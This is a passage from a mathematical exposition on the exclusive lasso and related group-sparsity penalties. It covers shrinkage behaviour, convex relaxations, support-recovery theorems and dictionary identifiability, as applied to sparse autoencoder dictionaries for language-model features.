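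In the first group, the lasso picks the same winner as the exclusive lasso and shrinks it less. Within a single group, both penalties subtract a constant and cut off at zero, so a lasso of suitable strength would give the same code for that group. The only difference is that the exclusive lasso sets a separate threshold for each group, 1.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Kowalski and Torrésani similarly observe that their solution also solves an ordinary lasso problem in which the error in each group has its own weight, which suggests that it suits data whose noise varies from group to group.

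The formula also implies that only the ratios within a group determine which entries survive. Multiplying the second group by 100 gives (20, 10), which becomes (10, 0). The largest entry is the only survivor if the second largest has at most L/(1 + L) of its magnitude, which is one half at L = 1. Depending only on ratios is useful when a concept can be faint on one token and strong on another, because a lasso threshold low enough to keep a faint dog feature may also keep a weak rival when the dog feature is strong.

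### A group that should be silent

Suppose that the first group contains species, the second contains trees, and the token is "dog". The second group's magnitudes, 0.2 and 0.1, are then noise, but the exclusive lasso still keeps a tree. A stronger penalty doesn't remove it, because the only nonzero feature in a group has weight y/(1 + L), which is never zero. The dog feature also shrinks by the same factor. At L = 14, the dog has weight 0.2 and the tree about 0.013, still a ratio of 15 to 1.

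The optimality conditions extend this to atoms that aren't perpendicular. If a group is silent, ‖z_G‖₁ is zero, so every atom in it must have a correlation of exactly zero with the residual. Noisy data almost never satisfy this condition. Gregoratti, Mestre and Buelga (2021) state the corresponding condition for general loss functions in *Exclusive Group Lasso for Structured Variable Selection*. In Kong and colleagues' seven-variable example, the group lasso set one pair of weights to zero, while the exclusive lasso kept one variable from every group, including that pair.

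This is a serious fault in a sparse dictionary. If one divided the 16,384 atoms in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data into groups of four and applied the exclusive lasso alone, with weights of either sign, a typical code would have at least 4,096 active atoms (one per group) instead of about 34.

Non-negative weights help a little. The condition for a silent group is then only that no atom in it has a positive correlation with the residual. If the correlations of three siblings were independent noise, symmetric around zero, this would happen on one token in eight. (The figures in this paragraph and the last are derivations from the optimality conditions.)

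Some researchers use the square root of the sum of squares instead, which makes the penalty a norm. Gregoratti and colleagues derived its shrinkage step, which has the same form except that a single value, determined by the data and shared by all groups, replaces L. This version can set every coefficient to zero, but it can't set one noisy group to zero while another stays active. In the numerical example, both groups are zero when the penalty strength is about 3.01 or more, and below that each group keeps a nonzero coefficient.

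Campbell and Allen regard it as an advantage that the exclusive lasso keeps at least one member of every group, and for their purposes it is. One of their examples is an index fund that should hold at least one stock from every financial sector. In a sparse dictionary, however, there is no reason for every token to activate a feature from each group, such as animals, trees and days of the week.

### Two close rivals

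The penalty also fails to select a single sibling when two are nearly equal. At L = 1, a group with magnitudes (3, 2.8) becomes about (1.07, 0.87). Both siblings shrink by the same amount, so the gap between them remains 0.2. The smaller one reaches zero only when L times this gap equals its original magnitude of 2.8, which happens at L = 14. By then the larger one has shrunk to 3/15 = 0.2, and the code has lost most of the signal it was supposed to represent.

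No other convex penalty that treats the two siblings alike can do better. This derivation assumes perpendicular atoms of unit length. Suppose such a penalty turns (3, 2.8) into (p, 0). By symmetry, it turns (2.8, 3) into (0, p). The shrinkage step of a convex penalty never increases the distance between two points. The inputs are 0.2√2 apart and the outputs are p√2 apart, so p is at most 0.2.

The exclusive lasso reaches this limit, and so does the plain lasso at a strength of 2.8. A rule that keeps only the largest member would return (3, 0), but it isn't convex, and near a tie a tiny change in the input would switch its answer from one sibling to the other. Keeping both siblings fails to enforce exclusivity, though it may well be the better answer if the two magnitudes reflect real uncertainty between a dog and a cat.

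### Adding an l1 term

Kong and colleagues combine the exclusive lasso with an ordinary l1 penalty of strength α. They prove that the shrinkage step then has two stages: first subtract α from every magnitude, stopping at zero, and then apply the exclusive shrinkage to what is left. (They omit the factor ½, so their strength β corresponds to L = 2β.)

With α = 0.3 and L = 1, the first stage turns (3, 1, 0.5) into (2.7, 0.7, 0.2), and the second turns that into (1.35, 0, 0). For an input of (0.2, 0.1), the first stage alone sets both values to zero. For perpendicular atoms, a group's coefficients are all zero exactly when its largest input magnitude is at most α, regardless of L. One can therefore set α according to the noise level and L according to the amount of competition.

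The drawback is that this shrinks the winning coefficient somewhat more and removes any animal that is actually present with a magnitude below 0.3. This is again an absolute threshold, but it can be much lower than one that also has to remove competing features.

The sparse group lasso of Friedman and Hastie adds an l1 term to the group lasso and also gives zeros between and within groups. It isn't a substitute, because a large coefficient doesn't raise the threshold for its siblings. At the same strengths, it sets the second group to zero but turns the first into about (1.73, 0.45, 0.13).

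The l1 term doesn't help separate close values either. The first stage turns (3, 2.8) into (2.7, 2.5), which leaves the gap at 0.2. The smaller value now reaches zero at L = 12.5, when the larger has again shrunk to 0.2.

### The tightest convex relaxation

Given these failures, one might look for a better convex penalty. Enforcing "at most one per group" literally would mean an infinite penalty for any code with two active siblings. That penalty isn't convex, because it allows a code with only "dog" active and a code with only "cat" active but not their average. A convex relaxation is a convex function that never exceeds the original penalty, and the tightest relaxation is the largest such function. Obozinski and Bach (2018), in *Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties*, prove that the exclusive lasso, in its square-root form, is the tightest in a particular sense.

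They begin with a penalty F on supports, which is 0 for the empty support, 1 for any other support with at most one member from each group, and infinite for the rest. They add a penalty on the size of the weights, here the squared Euclidean length. They then look for the largest function below this total that is convex and homogeneous, meaning that doubling the code doubles the function's value. Homogeneity makes the form of the resulting penalty independent of the units used to measure the weights.

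Homogeneity alone reduces the cost to a multiple of the code's Euclidean length if the support is allowed, and infinity otherwise. The tightest convex relaxation of this is a norm, and the proof identifies it through its dual norm. For a vector s, the dual norm is the largest value of s·z over allowed codes z of length 1. If the support is a given set A, this value is the length of s restricted to A. The best allowed set takes the largest entry from every group, so the dual norm is

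Ω*(s) = √(Σ_G max_{i∈G} sᵢ²)

The dual of a maximum within a group is a sum of absolute values, and Euclidean length is its own dual. The norm itself is therefore

Ω(z) = √(Σ_G ‖z_G‖₁²)

which is the exclusive lasso before squaring. In geometric terms, its unit ball is the smallest convex set that contains every allowed code of length 1. Gregoratti and colleagues describe the norm in the same way, as the cheapest way to build a code from pieces with one entry per group.

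The theorem doesn't show that the relaxation is close to the original rule. The relaxation penalizes a belief of 70% dog and 30% cat, coded as (0.7, 0.3), exactly as much as a certain dog, coded as (1, 0). Any convex penalty has a similar weakness. If it penalizes the two pure codes equally, it can't penalize any mixture of them more.

Obozinski and Bach also calculate how much of the original rule the relaxation retains. The relaxation replaces the ban with a penalty equal to the largest number of active members in any one group. Two active siblings therefore incur a penalty of 2 instead of infinity. The penalty is 1 whether a single group has one active member or a thousand groups have one each. The original penalty F also treated these two cases equally, so it never favoured silent groups.

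### "At most one", "exactly one" and "at least one"

Campbell and Allen cite a 2012 version of Obozinski and Bach's work, but they describe the constraint as exactly one variable from each group. Elsewhere they say that their aim is at least one. The first description gives the same norm. The best support in the proof already takes one entry from every group, so it makes no difference whether the rule also allows fewer. "At least one" would not give this norm. If all supports that satisfy it cost the same, the full support is among them, the dual norm becomes plain Euclidean length, and the relaxation sets nothing to zero. (Both points follow from Obozinski and Bach's formula for the dual norm.)

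The exclusive lasso almost always selects at least one variable from each group, because its squared penalty rarely sets a whole group to zero. It selects exactly one only when every other coefficient in the group is set to zero. Campbell and Allen acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee this, and they suspect that correlations between the variables affect how often it fails. The exclusive lasso doesn't guarantee "at most one" either, since it can keep two siblings, and it rarely selects none, which "at most one" would allow.

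### What a relaxation can lose

*Combinatorial Penalties* (El Halabi, Bach and Cevher, 2018) examines which rules are preserved under relaxation, and one of its examples is very close to the case of siblings. It has the same ban on two active members of a group, but the penalty on an allowed support is its number of active atoms instead of a constant 1. This seems better suited to sparse codes, since each additional active group increases the penalty. However, its tightest homogeneous relaxation is the plain lasso, which does not depend on the groups.

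The reason is that a homogeneous relaxation can add up allowed supports without limit. To cover a code in which dog and cat both have weight 1, it adds one copy of {dog} and one copy of {cat}, for a total penalty of 2, the same as the lasso's. Which relaxation is tightest therefore depends heavily on how the allowed supports are penalized. A constant penalty per support leads to the exclusive lasso and a penalty per atom leads to the lasso, although both start from the same ban.

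El Halabi and colleagues show that a penalty can keep the ban if it doesn't have to be homogeneous. The shares of the allowed supports must then add up to 1, so the code (1, 1), which needs a full copy of two supports, has an infinite penalty. But their criterion for preserving a rule covers only codes whose active weights all equal 1. The code (0.5, 0.5), which uses half a copy of each support, still has a finite penalty.

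They also show that even this kind of relaxation can be tight only for monotone rules, in which activating another atom never lowers the penalty. "Exactly one per group" isn't monotone, because activating an atom in a group with no active atoms can turn a forbidden support into an allowed one. The relaxation instead gives each support the lowest penalty of any allowed support that contains it. This weakens "exactly one" to "at most one", so a group no longer has to be active.

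For siblings, the non-homogeneous relaxation has a simple form, which one can derive from their definitions. Charge ½ for each active atom plus half the square of its weight, and forbid two active siblings. Now write a mixed code in one group as an average of pure codes, where sibling i has share αᵢ. The average cost is Σᵢ (αᵢ/2 + zᵢ²/(2αᵢ)), and the shares can add up to at most 1. Let T = ‖z_G‖₁. If T is at most 1, the cheapest shares are αᵢ = |zᵢ|. If T is larger, they are αᵢ = |zᵢ|/T. The penalty on the group is therefore

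T if T ≤ 1, and ½ + ½T² if T > 1

El Halabi and colleagues discuss this function for a single weight, where it is called Berhu. For a group's total, it equals the lasso when the group is weak and the exclusive lasso plus a constant when the group is strong. The threshold in the shrinkage step is the larger of L and LT. At L = 1, the strong group (3, 1, 0.5) becomes (1.5, 0, 0), as under the exclusive lasso, and the weak group (0.2, 0.1) becomes (0, 0), as under the lasso.

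The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a weak group. The change at T = 1 depends on the units of the weights and on how heavily atoms are penalized relative to squares, a kind of dependence that homogeneity had removed. The penalty is also still convex, so the limit for close rivals applies to it too. At L = 1, it turns (3, 2.8) into (1.07, 0.87), just as the exclusive lasso does.

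## Finding the active sibling when the dictionary is known

A language model's dictionary has more atoms than coordinates, so its atoms cannot all be perpendicular, and the shrinkage formula for a single group no longer gives the code. Suppose the right dictionary and groups are known, and only the code for one vector x is unknown. The exclusive lasso, which makes siblings compete, is worth using if it finds the right support more often than the plain lasso does in this setting.

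### A single active sibling

Let the dictionary consist of one group of unit-length atoms, and let x − b = w d_dog with w > 0. Any other code that reproduces x exactly satisfies

w = ‖x − b‖ = ‖Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ Σᵢ |zᵢ|‖dᵢ‖ = Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The inequality is the triangle inequality, which becomes an equality only if all the active atoms lie on one line. So if no two atoms are parallel, "dog" alone has the smallest l1 norm, however similar the dog and cat atoms are, and the plain lasso already finds the active sibling.

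Noise can cause the lasso to select the wrong sibling. With a single group, the exclusive lasso is equally vulnerable because the two methods give the same codes at suitable penalty strengths. The exclusive lasso can improve on the lasso only when there are several groups at once.

### Several groups at once

The lasso can fail even without noise when several atoms are active, because a wrong atom may resemble the sum of the right ones. The irrepresentable condition limits this resemblance. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026), a review, calls it sufficient and essentially necessary for the lasso to select only active variables.

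For comparison with the exclusive lasso, suppose that each group h has one active atom with a positive weight w_h, that there is no noise, and that the penalty is small. Approximate a rival atom from group G as well as possible by a weighted sum of the active atoms, and call the coefficients c_h. The optimality conditions then give these tests:

- The lasso keeps the rival out if |Σ_h c_h| < 1.
- The exclusive lasso keeps it out if |Σ_h c_h w_h| < w_G.

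The tests are identical when all the weights are equal. Otherwise, the exclusive lasso makes it harder for a rival to enter a group with a large weight than one with a small weight. The table uses the example of a token for a brown dog, with weight 3 on "dog", weight 1 on "brown", and perpendicular atoms for the two. It covers one rival at a time.

| Rival | c_dog | c_brown | Lasso test | Exclusive lasso test |
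|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", sibling of "dog" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 > 1, gets in | 2.4 < 3, kept out |
| "black", sibling of "brown" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 < 1, kept out | 1.5 > 1, gets in |

A stronger penalty doesn't rescue the weak group. As L grows, all the weights shrink towards zero and the residual approaches x − b itself. Each group then keeps only the atom with the largest correlation with x − b. For the colours, that is "black", with 1.5 against 1 for "brown". A very strong exclusive lasso is therefore a hard selection rule that scores every atom separately and takes one winner per group. (The tests and this limit are derivations.)

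### Two theorems by Campbell and Allen

Campbell and Allen prove their results for regression, where a response is a weighted sum of variables plus noise. Here the response is x − b, the variables are the p atoms, and the n observations are the coordinates. Their first theorem concerns prediction. It assumes that the rows of the data matrix are independent draws from one distribution, with no entry larger than B in size, that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that the exclusive penalty of the true weights is at most K. With g groups, the mean squared prediction error is then at most

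2(K + g)Bσ√(2 log(2p)/n) + 8(K + g)²B²√(2 log(2p²)/n)

This bound goes to zero as n grows with everything else fixed. For one group, it has essentially the same order as the corresponding lasso bound. If the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix also stays above a positive constant, the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

The assumptions are mild, but the bound is too loose for a dictionary of realistic size. With 16,384 atoms in 1,024 groups and 768 coordinates, the second term alone is more than 1.9 million B², while predicting zero for every coordinate would give a squared error of at most 4,096 B² if 64 atoms are active with weight 1. A code can also predict well with the wrong support. For example, a code that uses "cat" can reconstruct a dog token well.

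The second theorem, which appears only in the 2017 published version, does concern the support. It assumes exactly one true variable per group and a penalty strength at which the estimate also has one per group. The total signal must be large enough, and a quantity similar to the one in the irrepresentable condition must stay below a limit α. The limit for the lasso is 1, but α can be much larger. Campbell and Allen conclude that the exclusive lasso tolerates much stronger correlations than the lasso.

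The theorem is false as stated, and the brown dog is a counterexample. The example uses 100 coordinates with noise of variance 1. "Dog" is (1, 0, 0), "brown" is (0, 1, 0) and "black" is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), all followed by zeros. "Dog" has weight 30 and "brown" has weight 10. At L = 10 every assumption holds. The quantity that must stay below α is 0.08, while α is 1.82, and the total weight is 40, well above the required minimum of about 11. According to the theorem, the exclusive lasso should find the right support with a probability of at least 99%, but it almost always returns "dog" and "black". The error is in the last part of the proof, which needs a noise term to stay below a threshold. The proof then shows that this threshold is negative and falls further as the signal grows, which makes the required event less likely.

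### What Gregoratti and colleagues require of siblings

Gregoratti and colleagues prove a support-recovery theorem for the square-root form of the penalty. The theorem assumes that the active atoms are not close to linearly dependent, that the active weights lie between two positive bounds, and that every group has a similar number of active atoms, which rules out silent groups. It also assumes a condition on correlations, and the number of groups may grow only more slowly than n. Under these assumptions, a suitable sequence of penalty strengths recovers the support and the signs with probability at least 1 − exp(−n^η), for some η > 0 and all large enough n.

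The condition on correlations becomes simple when each group has one active atom. In the notation used above, every rival in group G must satisfy

√(Σ_h c_h²) < w_G / √(Σ_h w_h²)

With g equally strong groups, the right-hand side is 1/√g, which is 0.125 for 64 groups. If the active atoms are perpendicular, each inactive sibling must then have a cosine below 0.125 with the active one. Siblings that have absorbed their parent easily exceed this limit. For example, two atoms that each combine the animal direction with an equally long refinement have a cosine of 0.5 if the refinements are perpendicular to each other and to "animal".

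The condition is sufficient, not necessary. In the noiseless test, a cat atom with a cosine of 0.5 to "dog" and zero to every other active atom stays out. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer the exclusive lasso when the groups are equally strong. The sum of the |c_h| is at most √g times the square root on the left, so the condition forces it below 1, and the lasso passes its own test too. (This comparison is again a derivation.)

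Gregoratti and colleagues expected the exclusive lasso to bring no major gain over the lasso, because they consider a few active atoms per group to be hardly more restrictive than plain sparsity. They tested it by drawing 200 random atoms in 110 or 180 dimensions, splitting them into ten groups and making two atoms active in each group. Over 200 runs per setting, the exclusive lasso recovered signed supports at least as well as the lasso when its penalty strength was well chosen.

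### Where the exclusive lasso wins

Campbell and Allen report much larger gains on data with strong correlations and no silent groups. Their first toy example has 20 samples and 30 variables in five groups, with one true variable per group. The quantity in the irrepresentable condition is 2.603, above the limit of 1. As they relaxed the lasso's penalty, the first five variables to enter covered only three of the groups, so the lasso missed several true variables. The exclusive lasso kept at least one variable from every group at every penalty strength.

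The main simulations use 100 samples and 100 variables in five groups of 20, again with one true variable in each group. The correlation between variables i and j is w^|i−j| within a group and b^|i−j| between groups. The exclusive lasso's penalty was strong enough to leave one variable per group, and the lasso stopped at five variables. The "lasso with groups" ran until every group had a nonzero weight, then kept the variable with the largest weight in each. "Best single correlation" is the hard rule that picks the variable in each group most correlated with the response. The table gives the average number of true variables found, out of five.

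| w, b | Exclusive lasso | Lasso | Lasso with groups | Best single correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 4.40 | 2.54 | 3.82 | 2.98 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 4.86 | 3.24 | 4.30 | 3.32 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 5.00 | 4.40 | 4.60 | 4.08 |

In the first two rows, about two thirds of the exclusive lasso's advantage over the lasso disappears when the group information is applied after the lasso fit. Much of the gain therefore comes from knowing that every group contains a true variable. The remaining third may come from the competition within groups.

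These numbers need some caution because the 2015 preprint by Campbell and Allen describes the same set-up but reports different results. At w = b = 0.9, it gives 2.18 true variables for the exclusive lasso and 2.16 for the lasso. Only a two-step version did clearly better, with 3.76, compared with 4.28 in the published table. This version chooses a penalty strength with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, and then keeps the largest weight in each group.

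The two-step version also works with unequal strengths, where the strong penalty fails. With true weights of 1, −4, 2, 1 and −1 and both correlation parameters at 0.8, the exclusive lasso found 2.00 true variables, the lasso found 3.50, and the two-step version found all five. Selecting by the best single correlation also found 2.00, with the same prediction error as the exclusive lasso, 1.84. This agreement would be expected if the penalty was already close to its hard-selection limit. A moderate penalty fits all groups jointly, so the strong variables can account for their share of the response before a variable is selected from each group.

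Unequal group sizes did not cause the same problem. With groups of between 10 and 30 variables, the exclusive lasso found 4.90 true variables and the lasso found 3.10. In another set of runs, two of the five groups had two true variables each, so strict exclusivity did not hold. At w = b = 0.9, the exclusive lasso found an average of 6.70 of the seven true variables and added 0.30 false ones, while the lasso found 6.10 true variables and added 6.66 false ones.

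### Thirty-three molecules with uncertain positions

The application in Campbell and Allen is closer to a sparse dictionary. The nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum of a biological sample is roughly the sum of its molecules' spectra, weighted by concentration. The sample's chemical environment shifts each molecule's spectrum slightly to the left or right. Campbell and Allen took reference spectra for 33 molecules, each with 4,000 points, and added ten shifted copies of each. The eleven versions of a molecule's spectrum form a group, and exactly one of them has the correct shift.

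They simulated a spectrum with randomly chosen shifts, overlapping peaks and positive noise, and used each method to select one position per molecule. They then estimated the concentrations by least squares.

| Method | Error in concentrations | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive lasso | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Best single correlation | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Lasso | 2.09 | 0.80 |
| No correction for shifts | 2.87 | 2.61 |

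The lasso reconstructs the signal best, but its error in estimating the concentrations is about twice that of the exclusive lasso. The same could happen with activation vectors, where the reconstruction error can be low even when the method selects the wrong sibling. The hard rule comes close to the exclusive lasso, and the difference of 0.09 is smaller than the hard rule's standard error of 0.23. All 33 molecules are present, so every group has an active member.

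### Counting the supports that exclusivity rules out

We can measure how much the groups could help any method by counting the supports they allow. The counts below are derivations. Specifying one of 2ᵐ equally likely supports takes m bits, so a rule that removes one bit halves the number of candidates.

| Rule for 16,384 atoms, 64 of them active | Bits | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any 64 atoms | 599.8 | – |
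| Exactly one in each of 64 groups of 256 | 512.0 | 87.8 |
| At most one in each of 1,024 groups of 16 | 597.1 | 2.7 |

In the second row, each group offers 256 choices, or 8 bits. In the third, choosing which 64 of the 1,024 groups are active takes 341.1 bits, and choosing the sibling in each takes another 4 bits per group. Almost all the savings disappear because the active groups are not known in advance. A random choice of 64 atoms satisfies the rule of at most one active sibling per group about 15% of the time. With 4,096 groups of four and 34 active atoms, as in an average sample from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the rule saves only about 0.15 bits.

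Exclusivity therefore does little to narrow down the support as a whole when most groups are silent. But the count treats all supports as equally likely, and real mistakes don't spread evenly over them. If noise mostly confuses similar siblings, a rule against activating both could prevent more errors than we would expect from 2.7 bits, although it still wouldn't determine which one to keep.

### Codes with one atom per section

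Engineers have studied the case in the second row in detail because it gives a way to send messages through a noisy channel. *Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan, Tatikonda and Barron, 2019) describes a random dictionary divided into g sections of M atoms each. The sender picks exactly one atom from each section, multiplies it by a weight fixed in advance, and transmits the sum. Each of the M^g possible choices is a message, which the receiver decodes by finding the active atom in each section.

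In these codes, a sender who must choose exactly one atom from each section has fewer possible messages than one who may choose any g atoms, but Venkataramanan and colleagues show that the ratio of the two numbers of bits approaches 1 as the sections grow. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) notes that the dictionary could be smaller by a factor of e if any g atoms were allowed. Both papers use sections anyway because they make the codes easier to design and analyse. For someone trying to find a support, knowing the groups reduces the information needed by the difference between the two numbers of bits, which is at most about 1.44 bits per active atom.

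The theory of noisy channels turns these bits into tolerance for noise. A channel with signal-to-noise ratio r carries at most ½ log₂(1 + r) bits per coordinate. With 768 coordinates and known weights, reliably identifying any 64 atoms therefore requires r of roughly 1.95. One atom per group in 64 groups lowers this to 1.52, which allows about 28% more noise. At most one in each of 1,024 groups lowers it only to 1.94. (These are derived limits for equally likely supports, and a practical method would need a stronger signal.)

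The best possible decoder compares x with every permitted code, which is out of the question with 2⁵¹² of them. Rush and Venkataramanan (2017), in *The Error Probability of Sparse Superposition Codes with Approximate Message Passing Decoding*, analyse a fast alternative. It starts from a code of zeros and repeatedly computes a score sᵢ for each atom, from its current weight and its correlation with a corrected residual. The scores behave like the true weights plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². If the active atom has the known weight c, the best estimate of atom i's weight is

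c · exp(c sᵢ/τ²) / Σⱼ exp(c sⱼ/τ²)

where the sum runs over the atoms in the same section. The fraction is the probability that atom i is the active one. After the last round, the decoder keeps the largest weight in each section. Rush and Venkataramanan prove that, at any fixed rate below the channel's capacity, the probability of error falls almost exponentially with the number of coordinates.

When two siblings have close scores, this rule splits the weight between them if noise could explain the gap, and otherwise puts most of it on the sibling with the higher score. For example, with scores of (3, 2.8) and c = 3, the estimated weights are (1.94, 1.06) at τ = 1 and (2.75, 0.25) at τ = 0.5. The total is 3 in both cases, whereas the exclusive lasso has to shrink the larger weight to 0.2 before the smaller one reaches zero.

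Waiting before choosing a winner also helps in practice. Of the three fast decoders that Venkataramanan and colleagues describe, one makes final choices for a few sections in each round, while the other two keep revising probabilities for all sections. All three reach capacity as the code length grows to infinity, but the two that keep revising make fewer errors at finite lengths.

A sparse dictionary lacks several things these codes rely on. Its atoms aren't independent random vectors, its weights vary from token to token, and most of its groups are silent. Silence is the easiest to add. If a group of M siblings is active with probability π, the same Gaussian calculation gives sibling i the weight

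c · (π/M)eᵢ / (1 − π + (π/M)Σⱼ eⱼ), with eᵢ = exp((c sᵢ − c²/2)/τ²)

The prior probability of silence is 1 − π. With c = 3, τ = 0.5 and π = 1/16, scores of (3, 1, 0.5) give (3.00, 0.00, 0.00), and scores of (0.2, 0.1) give zeros to two decimal places. The rule can choose a dog and leave the trees silent, which the exclusive lasso alone almost never does. But it needs the typical weight of an active sibling, the noise level and the share of tokens on which each group is active.

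## Recovering an unknown dictionary from exclusive codes

All the methods above need a known dictionary to choose a sibling, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary. Exclusivity makes learning the dictionary harder because some combinations of atoms never occur in the data, but it also helps by weakening the conditions the dictionary has to satisfy. Both effects are clearest without parent atoms, so suppose for now that every atom is a sibling in some group.

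### The supports that have to occur

The main theorem of *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, by Garfinkle and Hillar, starts from the supports in the data, which together form a hypergraph. (A graph is the special case in which every support is a pair.) Let the dictionary have m atoms, with at most k of them active on any input. The theorem needs a collection H of supports, each with exactly k atoms, that meets four conditions:

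1. Every atom belongs to the same number r of supports in H.
2. For every atom, the supports in H that contain it have no other atom in common.
3. For every support in H, the data include more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) codes on that support, and any k of these codes are linearly independent. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m.
4. The atoms in the union of any two supports in H are linearly independent.

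Any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data with at most k active atoms per input is then the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms. If it reproduces the data only approximately and the error is small enough, the error in its atoms is at most proportional to the error in the data.

For example, suppose the first group is "dog", "cat" and "horse" and the second is "brown", "black" and "white", with one active atom in each. Then m = 6, k = 2, and there are nine possible supports. "Dog" belongs to three of them, dog–brown, dog–black and dog–white, which have only "dog" in common. The same holds for the other five atoms, so the supports meet the first two conditions with r = 3. The third condition requires at least 16 tokens for each pair, or 144 in total, and no two dog–brown tokens may have the same ratio of dog weight to brown weight.

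H doesn't have to contain every pair that occurs. Six pairs are enough if they form a ring: dog–brown, brown–cat, cat–black, black–horse, horse–white and white–dog. Each atom is then in two pairs, and 96 tokens suffice.

The second condition fails if every dog in the data is brown, because every support that contains "dog" then also contains "brown". One could add some of d_brown to d_dog and lower the weight on "brown" to compensate. The condition also fails if a parent feature is active whenever any of its children is.

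The first condition is more of a technicality, but it excludes some natural cases. If every group always has one active member, each support contains one atom from each group, so a group of M atoms accounts for M·r supports. This number has to be the same for all groups, so the theorem doesn't cover groups of different sizes that are always active. (This follows directly from the condition, which is sufficient but may not be necessary.)

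### Why no other dictionary fits

The published proof also handles noise. For exact data, one can derive the result for the ring of six pairs in a few steps.

The 16 brown-dog tokens lie in the plane spanned by d_dog and d_brown. A rival dictionary with six atoms has only 15 pairs of atoms, so at least two of these tokens must use the same rival pair. Their vectors point in different directions, so they span the plane, and the rival pair must span it too. By the same argument, each of the six planes is spanned by a rival pair as well as a true one.

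By the fourth condition, planes in the ring share a line only if their pairs share an atom. No atom belongs to three pairs, so three planes meet only at the origin, and a rival atom can belong to at most two of the six rival pairs. The six pairs have twelve places, so each of the six rival atoms must appear in exactly two pairs. Each rival atom therefore lies on the line shared by two planes, which is the line of a true atom. Two rival atoms can't lie on the same line, because they would then make up both pairs whose planes contain that line, and parallel atoms don't span a plane. The rival dictionary is therefore the true one.

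The argument never uses the rival dictionary's groups, so the rival's codes may activate any two atoms, including "dog" and "cat" together, and the result is still the true dictionary. A limit on the number of active atoms is therefore enough to recover the dictionary from exclusive data, without an exclusive penalty or knowledge of the groups. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* likewise concludes that, under its own conditions, any sparsity-constrained algorithm that reconstructs the data also recovers the dictionary.

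The limit on how many atoms each code may use has to be right. If the six atoms span four dimensions and the fitted codes may use four atoms, any four linearly independent directions in that space can reproduce all the data. The number of atoms in the fitted dictionary matters less. In the ring example, given enough tokens, a fitted dictionary with seven atoms must still contain at least five of the true ones, and one with eight must contain at least four.

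The third condition can require an absurd number of tokens, more than 10¹⁸² for each support when 64 of 16,384 atoms are active. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in simulations with small hypergraphs, a small fraction of their bound was almost always enough. Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang (2014), in *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning*, study the easier problem where the support of every data point is known in advance. They characterise the hypergraphs that generically leave only finitely many dictionaries. For six atoms in four dimensions, each atom's direction has three unknowns, 18 in total, and each point with a known pair of active atoms provides two equations. This count suggests that nine points could be enough, so most of the 144 tokens serve to identify the active atoms.

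### Siblings in one plane

The fourth condition is weaker than the usual condition for unique codes, which requires any 2k atoms to be linearly independent. Together, two supports of the animal–colour data contain at most two animals and two colours, so "dog", "cat" and "horse" can all lie in one plane, as long as no two of them are parallel.

Garfinkle and Hillar give an example of this weaker condition, although they don't describe it in terms of exclusive groups. It has five perpendicular atoms e₁ to e₅ and a sixth equal to e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The six atoms are arranged in order around a ring, and each support is a pair of neighbours. Every pair has one odd-numbered and one even-numbered atom, so the data are exclusive, with groups {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. The sixth atom depends on all three odd-numbered atoms, but any two supports together contain at most two of them.

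A larger example is the week. As described above, Engels and colleagues found the weekdays arranged in a circle in two language models. Suppose that the seven weekday atoms have unit length and are equally spaced around a circle centred on the origin. A second group contains seven cities, and their directions are independent of one another and of the weekday plane. Any two weekdays and any two cities are then linearly independent, so data with one weekday and one city per token can identify all 14 atoms. The twelve months would fail this test. "January" and "July" would be opposite each other on the same line, and a single atom could represent both if weights may be negative. (The spacing and the calculations below are constructed for illustration.)

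The dictionary is now identified, but the codes may not be. Tuesday lies halfway between Monday and Wednesday, and

d_Tuesday = 0.80 d_Monday + 0.80 d_Wednesday

If a token has both a weekday and a city, a limit of two active atoms rules out the right-hand side, because the city uses one atom and leaves only one for the weekday. If the token has only a weekday, both sides satisfy the limit. The theorem's guarantee for codes doesn't apply here because it requires every set of 2k atoms to be linearly independent.

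Requiring the code to be exclusive rules out the second reading. Any two exclusive codes together use at most two weekdays, and the directions for any two weekdays are linearly independent, so only one exclusive code can reproduce the token.

Choosing the code with the fewest atoms would also give "Tuesday", but only if the vector is exact. Suppose noise moves it slightly towards Wednesday within the plane. "Tuesday" alone no longer reproduces it exactly, but six pairs of weekdays do with positive weights, including Monday with Wednesday and Sunday with Wednesday. The plain lasso would select the nearest pair, Tuesday with a little Wednesday. Limiting the code to one weekday gives "Tuesday" with a small error.

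This is the right answer only if the token has one weekday. A model that gives equal probability to Monday and Wednesday, and no probability to Tuesday, could produce 0.5 d_Monday + 0.5 d_Wednesday, which equals 0.62 d_Tuesday. An exclusive code would encode this as a weak Tuesday.

### When the weights never vary

The third condition also requires the weights to vary. Suppose instead that every active atom has weight 1 and that every group always has one active member. The animal–colour data then consist of only nine points:

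x = b + d_animal + d_colour

Here d_animal is the atom for the active animal and d_colour the atom for the active colour. Adding any vector v to the atoms for "dog", "cat" and "horse" and subtracting v from the offset b leaves every data point unchanged, because every token has exactly one animal and the two changes cancel. The colours allow a second, independent shift.

*A Dictionary Learning Approach for Factorial Gaussian Models* (Sübakan, Traa and colleagues, 2015) proves that this ambiguity remains even if the active atoms are known for every input. With K groups of M atoms, the matrix whose columns are the codes has rank at most KM − (K − 1), so there are fewer independent equations than atoms. Two groups of three, for example, give at most five independent equations for six atoms. The model has no offset, so a shift in one group must be cancelled by shifts in the others, for example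 by adding v to every animal and subtracting it from every colour. With an offset, the number of free vectors rises from K − 1 to K.

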